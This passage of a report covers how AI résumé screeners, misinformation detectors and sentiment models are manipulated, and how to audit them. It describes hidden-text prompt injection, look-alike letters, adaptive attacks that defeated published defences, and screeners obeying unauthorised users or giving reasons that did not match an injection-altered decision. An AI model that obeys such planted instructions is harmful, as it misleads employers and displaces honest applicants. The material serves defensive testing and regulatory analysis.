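Another defence limits what can pass from the document to the scorer. One program extracts a few fixed fields, such as years of experience, highest degree and skills from an approved list, and the scorer, a separate program, receives only those. A field that accepts only a number cannot hold an instruction to rate the candidate highly. A false notice that the employer has relaxed its requirements would not reach the scorer either, because the scorer takes the requirements from the employer's own records.

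Extracting résumé details into set fields works only if the fields are narrow. The name and job title are free text, and many of the attacks by Mu and colleagues worked best there. The extracting program still reads the whole résumé, so an instruction in it could lead the program to enter ten years of experience instead of two. Honest applicants can also lose out, because an unusual qualification may not fit any field.

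#### Why none of this stops a false skills list

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would let a false list of skills through, because the list contains no instruction. Fixed fields may even help the attacker by presenting the false skills as clear matches for the job requirements.

Cleaning the text can remove a list of skills hidden in a résumé. If the list is visible, no analysis of the résumé alone can show whether the applicant has those skills. Two applicants could submit identical résumés, one true and one false, and any program that receives only the résumé must give both the same score. The employer needs outside evidence, such as a skills test or a reference. Detecting a well-written false news report or a fake review in ordinary language also requires outside evidence.

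### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

Researchers usually test a new defence on a fixed set of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks designed to defeat them. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates.

The automated attacks worked in a loop. A program proposed several texts, tried them on the protected system, scored the results and used the best ones to write the next batch. In one version, an LLM suggested changes to the most successful texts. In another, the researchers trained the LLM further, rewarding it for each success. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences.

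The table covers the defences against prompt injection for which the paper reports a success rate.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text comes from outside | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to use separate channels | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the legitimate request | 96% |
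| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 71% |
| MELON | Repeats the task without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. A defence's score on a fixed test can therefore be almost no guide to how it performs against an attacker who adapts. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors, taken together, succeeded on all of them.

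The injections that got past the detectors often looked like routine office notes. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many legitimate documents. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem either.

DataSentinel flagged nearly every honest résumé in the hireEZ test, but when Nasr and colleagues used it to protect a model that was supposed to score sentiment, it missed their attack every time. DataSentinel instructs an LLM to repeat a secret word and ignore the document. If the LLM does not repeat the word, it flags the document as containing an injection. The attack described sentiment as one step in deciding whether a message was spam, and the model then sorted messages for spam instead. It was over 80% accurate at the attacker's task, about the same as with no defence.

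These results show that someone can break the defences, but not how often a real attacker would. The researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and when they attacked the detectors, they could see the detector's confidence after each attempt. Many tests involved assistants that send messages or change files, where an attacker wants to trigger a particular action rather than get a better score. The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences, and newer models may do better.

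Newer defences also need testing against adaptive attacks before anyone relies on them. Roy and colleagues used fixed attacks in 2026 and say that they did not cover adaptive ones. The test of simplifying claims before fact-checking did not cover them either. TextBugger, run at its default settings against CluCERT, still succeeded on 41% of film reviews and 30% of news texts.

### Do imperfect defences still help?

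Zhang and colleagues argue that detectors remain valuable even if a sophisticated attack could defeat them, because the applicants in their data used only simple attacks. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are easy to install and can stop unsophisticated attacks, but they object to treating a detector as proof of security.

For an employer, the argument is sound as long as the response to a flag takes little effort and does no harm. Most applicants submit once, receive no score and copy their wording from social media. A filter that stops 95% of copied attacks and 5% of tailored ones would stop 93% of all attacks if 2% were tailored, but only 50% if half were.

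That mix could change quickly, because one skilled person can develop an attack and thousands of others can copy it. If many employers buy the same screening product, someone with access to a single account could use it to test different wordings, then publish one that works on every employer's system.

The argument is much weaker for platforms and trading systems. A propagandist can easily try many rewrites of a story, and an attacker with money at stake in a trade could try far more. Operators of these systems should assume that someone will tailor an attack to their defence, and should limit the effect of any single verdict.

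### Which defence suits which system

| Defence | Résumé screening | Misinformation detection | Sentiment and trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character cleaning | Worth using, with care over names in other alphabets | Stops look-alike letters but not code words | Worth using, especially to protect company names |
| Reading only displayed text | Best defence against hidden skills and instructions | Useful when software collects web pages | Removes hidden clauses from web headlines, but not visible false ones |
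| Adversarial training | Can reduce sensitivity to wording, but needs regular updates | Helps with familiar changes of style | Helps with familiar synonyms and paraphrases |
| Certified masking | Poor fit, because hidden lists add too many words | Covers a few edits but not a rewritten story | Poor fit for headlines, where one word can reverse the meaning |
| Separating instructions from data | Stops many copied instructions but not false skills | Helps an LLM that reads web pages, but not against false evidence | Stops some inserted orders but not false news |
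| Injection detectors | Miss most hidden text, which contains no instruction | Useful as a first filter for web pages | Useful as a first filter for web news |
| Fixed fields | Limit what an instruction can change, but someone must verify the values | Hard to apply to claims in free text | Can restrict output to a company and an event, but either may be false |

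## How should an organisation test these systems, and does human review help?

An employer has to test its screener with the model, prompt and files it uses. Published results cannot replace this test, because a defence that works on one model can fail on another.

### An audit in seven steps

The example here is an employer with 10,000 applications a year, but a platform or trading firm can follow the same steps.

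1. Name the decision and who gains from changing it. "Software scores résumés" is too vague to test. "Applicants who score below 60 get a rejection email and nobody opens the file" is specific, and it shows that applicants just under 60 gain most from a small push.
2. Write the threat model. An applicant controls one file, submits it once and never sees the score. A recruiter with a friend among the applicants can type requests into the system. Testers should get the same access and the same number of attempts as the attacker.
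3. Build matched pairs of texts that differ only in the manipulation. Add a third version with harmless text of the same length, because a longer résumé may score differently for that reason alone.
4. Test the whole pipeline. Upload real PDFs to a test vacancy and save what each stage produces, from the extracted text to the recruiter's screen. One parser may drop a hidden skill that another keeps.
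5. Measure attack success and false rejection together, with the same settings.
6. Repeat the tests after any change to the model, prompt, parser or cutoff.
7. Monitor live inputs for manipulations that the tests did not include.

Tests with matched pairs need a baseline, because scores also change for trivial reasons. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) compare the effect of demographic cues in hiring with a "noise floor", the amount by which results change when they swap names or alter typography. An organisation can make the same comparison when it tests for manipulation. Roy and colleagues found no consistent difference between groups of Indian surnames, yet GPT-OSS-120B scored one weakened IT résumé at 55 under one surname and 78 under another. When noise can be that large, a ten-point gain after hidden text is added to a single résumé would not show that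 the text caused it.

Testers should measure attack success only on candidates whose unmanipulated résumé was rejected, since the others had nothing to gain. They should measure false rejection on unmanipulated résumés that qualified people have already judged suitable. Measuring only attack success would have missed the main drawback of the combined defence by Mu and colleagues, which is that it also made the model accept far fewer unmanipulated candidates.

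Even a small change to a prompt justifies a new test. Chen and Xiao gave Gemma-2-2B the same request first as plain text and then in the model's own chat format. With the chat format, the better candidate scored higher in 58% of comparisons, up from 29%. But the share of decisions that changed with the résumé's presentation also rose, from 36% to 46%, which a team tracking only accuracy would have missed.

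An organisation can start monitoring by comparing the displayed and extracted text in every file. If 5,000 applications arrive each month and 1% normally contain hidden text, the expected count is 50, and chance alone would rarely produce more than about 70. A count of 90 would be a reason to check whether a new trick has appeared on social media or a new template contains leftover white text.

### A worked case with 210 résumés

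Roy and colleagues designed test résumés so that they knew which ones should do better. They took 14 jobs in India, in fields from software to medicine, and had GPT-5.6 write one résumé for each that met every requirement. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications, or added up to three preferred ones, in every combination. This gave 15 versions per job. Four models judged each version 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations.

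Fifteen specialists checked samples of the pairs, and about 80% of their 186 judgments agreed with the intended order. That supports the design, but the specialists still disagreed with the "right" answer about one time in five.

The table shows how often the result moved in the right direction when required qualifications disappeared, as a share of the 14 jobs.

| Model | Yes-or-no verdict, one removed | Score out of 100, one removed | Yes-or-no verdict, three removed | Score out of 100, three removed |
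|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 86% | 36% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 79% | 86% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 79% | 14% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 100% | 79% | 100% |

Scores respond to missing qualifications much more often than verdicts do, though the measure overstates how responsive they are. It counts any fall in the average score, however small, and random variation alone would lower the score in about half the jobs. In the software job, removing evidence of automated testing raised DeepSeek's estimated score by two points. With three qualifications missing, however, scores fell in nearly every job, more often than chance can explain.

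An employer that uses scores must choose a cutoff, which may not match the model's own verdicts. Roy and colleagues measured how well the best cutoff reproduced each model's verdicts, using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on shortlisted and rejected résumés. Balanced accuracy was 99% for Nemotron but only 78% for DeepSeek. Nemotron's verdicts hardly changed when qualifications were missing, so high agreement does not prove that a model screens well. An employer should test the rule it will apply and check the results against people's judgments.

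MiniMax detected only 26% of the missing required qualifications, compared with 87% for DeepSeek, so a checklist of qualifications may not be a safer choice, even though a recruiter can verify each item.

#### The order of the résumés

When the models compared two résumés, all four picked the stronger one more often if it appeared second. Roy and colleagues report a difference of 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek. Both models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it appeared first. The researchers conclude that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win, but this doesn't necessarily follow, because the models could declare a tie. When the models ranked four résumés, the strongest did best if it appeared last.

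An applicant usually can't choose a position in the prompt, so the effect of position is mainly a source of unfairness and noise. It can also distort an audit. If testers always put the manipulated résumé last, they will credit the manipulation with any advantage that came from the résumé's position. They should run each pair in both orders. Roy and colleagues tested all 24 possible orders of four résumés, but ten résumés have more than 3.6 million, so testers have to shuffle longer lists at random.

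#### Who may change the rules

Attacks can also come from inside the organisation. In one test, an ordinary user asked models to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. With only the hiring rule in the prompt, the models complied about 65% of the time. Adding an instruction that no user could change the rule cut this to 6%, as did adding a list of which users could change what. Also applying Spotlighting to the user's request reduced compliance to about 1%.

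The application supplied the user's identity separately, so typing "I am the administrator" into a request did not count as proof. The list of permissions is better than a total ban because it allows legitimate exceptions. With the list and Spotlighting combined, three of the four models obeyed every request from authorised users in at least one test. GPT-OSS-120B also refused every unauthorised request and every false claim of authority.

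To protect against instructions inside résumés, the paper tested a warning, markers, Spotlighting and an encoding that the model had to decode. Its summary reports that compliance fell from about 96% to below 6%. The 96% cannot be an average over all four models, because only three of them frequently obeyed the instructions without protection. The 6% does not apply to Nemotron, on which Spotlighting failed, so an employer that used Spotlighting with Nemotron because of this summary would get little of the protection it expected.

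Even the best of these controls relies on the model to follow permissions. Roy and colleagues recommend that the application itself enforce permissions for important actions, so that a model that follows instructions from the wrong person still cannot change an applicant's status. Their experiment did not include file parsing, so it covers only part of the audit above.

#### When the reasons do not match the decision

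Roy and colleagues also asked the models to give reasons for their decisions, and checked those reasons in 2,191 cases where the original decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed the decision in 93 cases, and the reasons had a new fault in all of them. The attack failed in the other 2,098 cases, and the reasons had a new fault in only eight of those.

The résumé and the rules had not changed, so if the first decision was correct, no accurate reasons could support the opposite one. That makes the result of 93 out of 93 less surprising. The result still suggests using a simple program to catch cases where the model shortlists a candidate even though its own assessment lists a mandatory requirement as unmet. This check would miss cases where the model also changes the assessment to "met" and invents an explanation, because the record then looks consistent. Finding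 those cases requires comparing the record with the résumé.

### Ready-made tests

Testers can use CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues published in 2020 for testing a language system's behaviour without looking inside it. It uses simple cases with a known answer, changes that should make no difference, such as swapping a name, and changes that should move the result in a known direction, such as removing a required qualification.

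CheckList finds only the failures that someone thought to test for. A stable program can also be useless. One that gives every applicant a score of 70, for example, would pass every test in which the score should stay the same.

TextAttack is an open-source toolkit that automates attacks such as TextFooler. A tester chooses a goal, limits on how much the text may change, a way of changing words and a search method. Cristescu and Spînu (2026) used it on a RoBERTa fake-news detector that had an F1 score of 99.5%. TextFooler changed the detector's verdict on 686 of 800 test articles, PWWS on 644 and TextBugger on 540. The altered articles had about 34 changed words each, and the typical article in the collection has 511 words.

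The researchers then retrained the detector on altered articles and reported an F1 of 99% on a mixed test set. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the altered articles in that set came from the same three attacks and had fooled the old detector, and nobody attacked the retrained one. Buyers of a "hardened" system should ask whether the seller attacked it again after hardening it.

TextAttack works on plain text, so it does not produce PDFs with hidden layers. It also does not check that a rewritten story still makes the same claim. Testers have to do both themselves.

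### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose that five of 100 manipulated résumés succeed. The measured rate is 5%, but another 100 could easily give a different number. With *n* trials and a measured rate *p*, one standard 95% interval for the true rate is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96. For five in 100, the interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. The attack might work once in 45 attempts or once in nine.

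| Claim | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| The attack succeeds less than 3% of the time | 100 with no successes |
| The attack succeeds less than 1% of the time | 300 with no successes |
| The success rate is 5%, give or take one point | About 1,800 |
| A defence cuts the success rate from 10% to 5% | About 435 with the defence and 435 without |

The last row gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Matched pairs can reduce the number needed because each résumé serves as its own comparison.

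These figures assume that every trial is independent, but repeated calls on the same résumé are not independent. If testers run ten résumés ten times each and the correlation between runs of the same résumé is 0.5, the 100 trials provide about as much information as 18 independent ones (100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The 16,800 evaluations by Roy and colleagues are not all independent either. Nemotron's 14% in the table above is two jobs out of 14, with an interval of 4% to 40%.

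Chen and Xiao dealt with this by resampling whole occupations instead of single comparisons. With plain prompts, they estimated 62% for Llama-3.1-8B, with an interval from 51% to 71%. They had only 17 occupations and describe the intervals as pilot-scale evidence. An employer that recruits for three kinds of job should report results for each, since even a thousand tests on accountants would reveal little about nurses.

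### Do reviewers correct the machine?

Employers often rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well this works when the software is biased. They gave 528 people four minutes to choose three of five applicants for a job. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were about equally qualified, and the fifth applicant was plainly unqualified. Participants first chose without help and then with simulated AI recommendations. The table covers high-status jobs.

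| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Strongly favour white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Strongly favour the other group | 0% | 9% |

When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices matched that bias almost exactly. Even those who called the recommendations poor were strongly influenced by them. They became 45 points less likely to favour white applicants than they were without AI when the recommendations strongly favoured the other group.

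The 90% figure can be converted into each applicant's chance of selection. Choosing three of four qualified applicants, two from each group, always gives one group two places and the other group one. Under the strongest bias towards white applicants, each white applicant had about a 95% chance of selection and each of the others about 55%, compared with 75% for everyone without bias.

This experiment does not show that reviewers would accept a weak candidate because an AI recommended one. The four qualified applicants were equally good, so following the AI did not lower the quality of the choice, and the AI never recommended the unqualified applicant. Participants still chose that applicant in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), which Wilson and colleagues excluded from the analysis. Since these online volunteers chose an obviously unsuitable person without any encouragement, four minutes is probably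 too short for them to catch a careful deception. Professional recruiters may do better, though previous hiring experience made no clear difference here.

#### Content moderation and fact-checking

The design of AI advice matters a great deal in content moderation. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people reported illegal posts on a mock social network and chose which German law each post broke. One group got a single AI suggestion with a reason, another got arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI help.

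When the AI was wrong, 46% of people who saw a single suggestion chose the right law, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When it was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The reduction in mistakes seems worth the extra time, since weighing the arguments took a median of 236 seconds instead of 204.

Mistakes close to the right answer misled people most. This makes manipulation harder to catch, since an attacker would aim for a plausible wrong verdict. The study excluded people who reported harmless posts, so it cannot show which design leads to more false accusations. Its participants were ordinary users filing reports, and a platform's trained moderators may behave differently.

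In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind. They focused on 280 sentences that an AI checker was unsure about. People working alone judged 71% of these correctly, compared with 61% for the AI. Showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right, and did not detectably lower it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

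After the same pool of people had practised, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered their accuracy. An organisation therefore needs to test its reviewers again as they gain experience.

Some results are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to check cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses from its wrong advice. Reviewers checked one requirement at a time, which may be easier than choosing the best of five applicants. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two leading answers to difficult questions. Their accuracy rose by 17 points when the model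 was right and did not clearly change when it was wrong.

These studies measure how people respond to wrong advice in general. None used deliberately manipulated text, so they are indirect evidence about attacks.

### What a reviewer needs in order to catch manipulation

A reviewer can catch a manipulation only if the screen shows something that gives it away.

| Manipulation | What the reviewer needs | What happens otherwise |
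|---|---|---|
| Hidden skills or instructions | The original page next to the extracted text | A summary that includes the false skills looks normal |
| Look-alike letters | The text as displayed, and a reason to open the case | The wrong verdict stands |
| A false job in plain sight | A reference or a skills test | The file looks like an honest one |
| A reworded false story | Evidence from sources the attacker does not control | Sober wording makes the story more believable |
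| A flood of fake reviews | Account histories and posting times | Each review looks ordinary |

Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI when they had to record their own decision before seeing its advice. A recruiter could likewise read the résumé and write down a decision before opening the AI's score. This takes longer, so an employer may have to reserve it for candidates near the cutoff and a random sample of the rest.

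Sending people only the cases in which the AI is unsure saves time. In the fact-checking study, accuracy was 91% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and a majority vote of people given evidence decided the rest, compared with 88% for the AI alone. However, an attacker could exploit this arrangement with a hidden instruction that makes the AI give a wrong verdict confidently, because no person would then review the case. People should therefore review some of the confident cases too.

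Reviewers who open only the shortlist will not see applicants who were displaced by a manipulated résumé or rejected by a faulty scanner. If 1% of rejections are wrong, a random sample of 300 rejected applications has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong rejection. Reviewing that sample at four minutes a file takes 20 hours. Some accepted candidates should be mixed in, and the scores removed, so that reviewers cannot guess what the software decided.

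An employer can test its reviewers the same way it tests its software, by adding résumés with known manipulations to their queue. If the reviewers catch 12 of 40, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 18% to 45%, so the employer should not rely on them to stop an attack that the software missed.

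## What do laws and standards require?

As of December 2026, the main hiring rules in force cover discrimination and disclosure, not manipulated text. The EU's AI Act will require recruitment software to resist manipulated inputs starting in December 2027.

| Rule | When it applies | Main duties in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit, published results, notice to candidates |
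| California civil rights regulations | Since 1 October 2025 | No discrimination through automated systems; records kept for four years |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendments | Since 1 January 2026 | Notice of AI use; no discriminatory use |
| California privacy regulations on automated decisions | From 1 January 2027 | Notice before use, access to information and, in some cases, a right to opt out |
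| Colorado SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Notice, and an explanation after an adverse decision |
| EU AI Act, high-risk recruitment systems | From 2 December 2027 | Risk management, human oversight, resistance to manipulated inputs |

### Recruitment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as "high-risk". In the European Commission's examples, a tool that ranks or scores CVs is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, while software that only organises CV data into a searchable database is exempt, and a tool that helps candidates tailor their CVs is outside the category. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the classification, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

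If an employer buys its text-extraction software separately, that software might fall under the exemption for organising CV data, even if it passes skills listed in hidden text to a high-risk ranking tool. The ranking tool's supplier would still have to make the tool resistant to this kind of manipulation.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their safeguards must cover "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Commission's copy of the article predates the July 2026 amendments, so a supplier should check the current consolidated text.

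A hidden instruction to rate a candidate highly seems to fit this wording well, because the applicant may submit a file but has no permission to direct the employer's software. A false skill listed openly is a harder case, because a model that credits it has read the résumé correctly. The article sets no maximum attack success rate, so "appropriate" protection will depend largely on technical standards. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms to machine-learning research.

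The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because standards were late. Systems already on the market by the new date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old, vulnerable screener. Suppliers of LLM screeners often replace the underlying model, so whether the rules apply could depend on whether a replacement counts as a significant change.

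### State and city rules in the United States

American discrimination law applies to hiring software. It covers disparate impact, where a neutral practice unintentionally disadvantages a protected group. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directs federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority (Chang, 2026), so private lawsuits and state rules have become more important.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year, publish the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally weighted factors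 can therefore avoid the audit.

Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the city had missed, while the city had found one. Some of the 17 may not be actual violations, so the true gap may be smaller.

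Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to require notice when employers use AI in employment decisions and to ban discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). California's civil rights regulations apply existing discrimination law to automated systems and make an employer's anti-bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a dispute. The state's privacy regulations give applicants rights over some automated decisions, and businesses that already use such tools must comply by 1 January 2027.

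Colorado never applied the broad AI law it passed in 2024. In May 2026 it replaced that law with SB 26-189, which covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A legal challenge by xAI could delay the new law. Employers will have to describe the tool's role within 30 days of a decision against someone, CFO Dive reports. People will be able to correct wrong personal information and, in some cases, get a human to reconsider. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so people cannot sue under it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

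### What a bias audit calculates

The central number in a New York City audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group.

If an employer selects 24% of one group and 30% of the most-selected group, the ratio is 24/30 = 0.8. For a tool that scores candidates, the audit uses the share of each group that scores above the median. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and only requires the employer to publish the result.

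A screener that follows hidden instructions could do well on this measure. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and the screener advances 240 from one and 300 from the other, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.80. If ten applicants in each group who would have been rejected add hidden instructions, and the screener advances all 20, the selection rates become 25% and 31%, and the ratio rises to 0.81. A screener that advanced only applicants with hidden text would get a perfect 1.0 if such applicants were equally common in both groups.

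The ratio compares groups and does not measure whether the selected people are qualified, so an auditor would need matched résumés, with and without the manipulation, to detect its effect. An overall ratio can also hide unfairness. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites Stanford research which found that a tool can pass an aggregate audit while systematically screening out particular groups.

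### What *Mobley v. Workday* means for suppliers

The leading American case tests whether a company that sells screening software is itself liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies discriminating and says its technology uses only applicants' qualifications.

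The federal court in northern California accepted early on that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers, because the customers had plausibly given Workday their traditional job of advancing and rejecting candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim.

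On 22 June 2026, the judge held that under California law Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so the law could apply even to applicants outside the state. The judge dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

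Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Workday also failed to get an immediate appeal of a ruling that lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law, and dates that decision to 6 July. All these rulings concern which claims can proceed, and none finds that Workday discriminated.

The case makes it risky for suppliers to assume that only the employer will be held responsible for a screener's decisions. Contracts may not shift that risk. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Colorado's new law voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of these tools.

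*Mobley* is about discrimination, so it does not settle who is responsible when hidden text fools a screener. An employer in that position would probably have to rely on its contract with the supplier. *Mobley* would be more relevant if a hidden-text detector wrongly flagged one protected group more often than others, because rejected applicants could argue that the detector had a disparate impact.

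### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess systemic risks each year, including effects on elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Article 34 requires them to consider how "intentional manipulation" of the service affects those risks, including through fake accounts and automated exploitation. This seems to cover a propagandist who rewords a story until the detector passes it. The DSA does not make all false content illegal, so a platform may respond by showing a post to fewer people or adding a label.

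Independent auditors must check compliance at least once a year, and platforms must publish the reports. It is unclear how thoroughly the published audits examine ways of evading automated detection. An auditor can confirm that a platform assessed its risks and has moderation controls without measuring how many reworded false stories get through. A favourable audit opinion is therefore weak evidence that a detector resists attack, unless the report states which attacks the auditor tried, how often they worked and how many true stories the detector flagged.

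### Market manipulation and trading controls

Planting a false report to move a share price is illegal in the EU and the United States. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans people from spreading information that gives false or misleading signals about a security if they knew, or should have known, that it was false. The American equivalent, Rule 10b-5, bans untrue statements of important facts and schemes to defraud in connection with buying or selling securities.

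The law is less straightforward for text that deceives only software. A headline with a look-alike letter in the company's name makes no false statement to a human reader. A prosecutor could still call it a fraudulent scheme, and the EU regulation also covers deceptive conduct likely to affect a price. But an edit that makes one fund miss a headline may not affect the price. In that case, breaking into the news feed may be a simpler charge than market manipulation.

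Separate rules limit the damage a trading program can do. The EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to test and monitor their systems, set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders and be able to cancel all outstanding orders in an emergency. In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be erroneous. These rules don't require firms to check headlines for invisible characters. An order based on a manipulated headline can also look normal, so a limit may reduce the loss without revealing the attack.

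For sentiment scores based on reviews, consumer law is more relevant. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews, including ones written by AI. It also restricts some ways of suppressing negative reviews.

### Voluntary guidance from NIST and OWASP

Two widely used guides cover manipulated text more specifically than most of these laws, but both are voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in 2025. It uses "evasion" for changing an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, and "poisoning" for corrupting the data a model learns from. TextFooler's word substitutions therefore count as evasion. For generative models, NIST also uses the term "indirect prompt injection".

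NIST warns that existing defences have limits and often involve trade-offs, such as lower accuracy. It suggests designing systems to assume that prompt injection is possible whenever a model processes untrusted material. One way is to give the model that reads outside text fewer permissions than the rest of the system.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for LLM applications. Its examples include a résumé with instructions to recommend the candidate, written in white text on a white background. OWASP advises developers to mark outside content clearly, restrict what the model can do, check the format of its output, require human approval for high-risk actions and test the system with simulated attacks.

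An employer can make this advice legally binding by writing it into a contract, for example by requiring the supplier to test for hidden text before each major update. But following either guide does not guarantee protection, because adaptive attackers have broken several of the techniques that such guidance recommends.

### Rejecting or dismissing someone over hidden text

In most of the United States, a private employer can reject an applicant for any reason the law does not forbid. Deliberately hiding instructions or false qualifications in an application is very likely a lawful reason, as long as the employer treats all applicants alike. There seems to be little case law on this. The nearest example in Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* comes from Brazil, where a court fined two lawyers for hiding white text in a petition. The text instructed the court's AI to review the petition but not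 to challenge it. Courts have special powers over the lawyers who appear before them, so the case is a poor guide to what an employer may do.

Dismissing an employee usually requires more care than rejecting an applicant, especially in countries where an employer must show a fair reason and follow a fair procedure. An invented degree gives the employer a strong case, whether it appeared in visible or hidden text. The case is much weaker if the hidden text listed only skills the employee really has, because the employer would have to argue that the concealment alone destroyed its trust.

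An honest applicant in the United States who is rejected after being wrongly flagged, or because of white text left in a template, may never learn the reason. The applicant may also have no remedy unless the rejection was discriminatory or broke a specific state rule. Applicants in the EU have more protection. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Where it allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human involvement and contest the result.

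The Ohio Employer Law Blog advises employers not to let AI reject applicants on its own. Mintz's *The Risks of AI Prompt Injections in the Workplace* calls meaningful human review the most important safeguard, although the experiments with reviewers suggest that people often defer to the software. Mintz also recommends checking backgrounds, interviewing candidates in person and keeping records in case someone challenges the decision.

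The safest course is to tell applicants in advance that hidden text is not allowed, and to show flagged applicants the passage and ask them to explain it before rejecting them. This takes little work when only about one résumé in a hundred is affected. If an applicant cannot explain the text but is otherwise promising, the employer can ignore the hidden text and judge the visible résumé.
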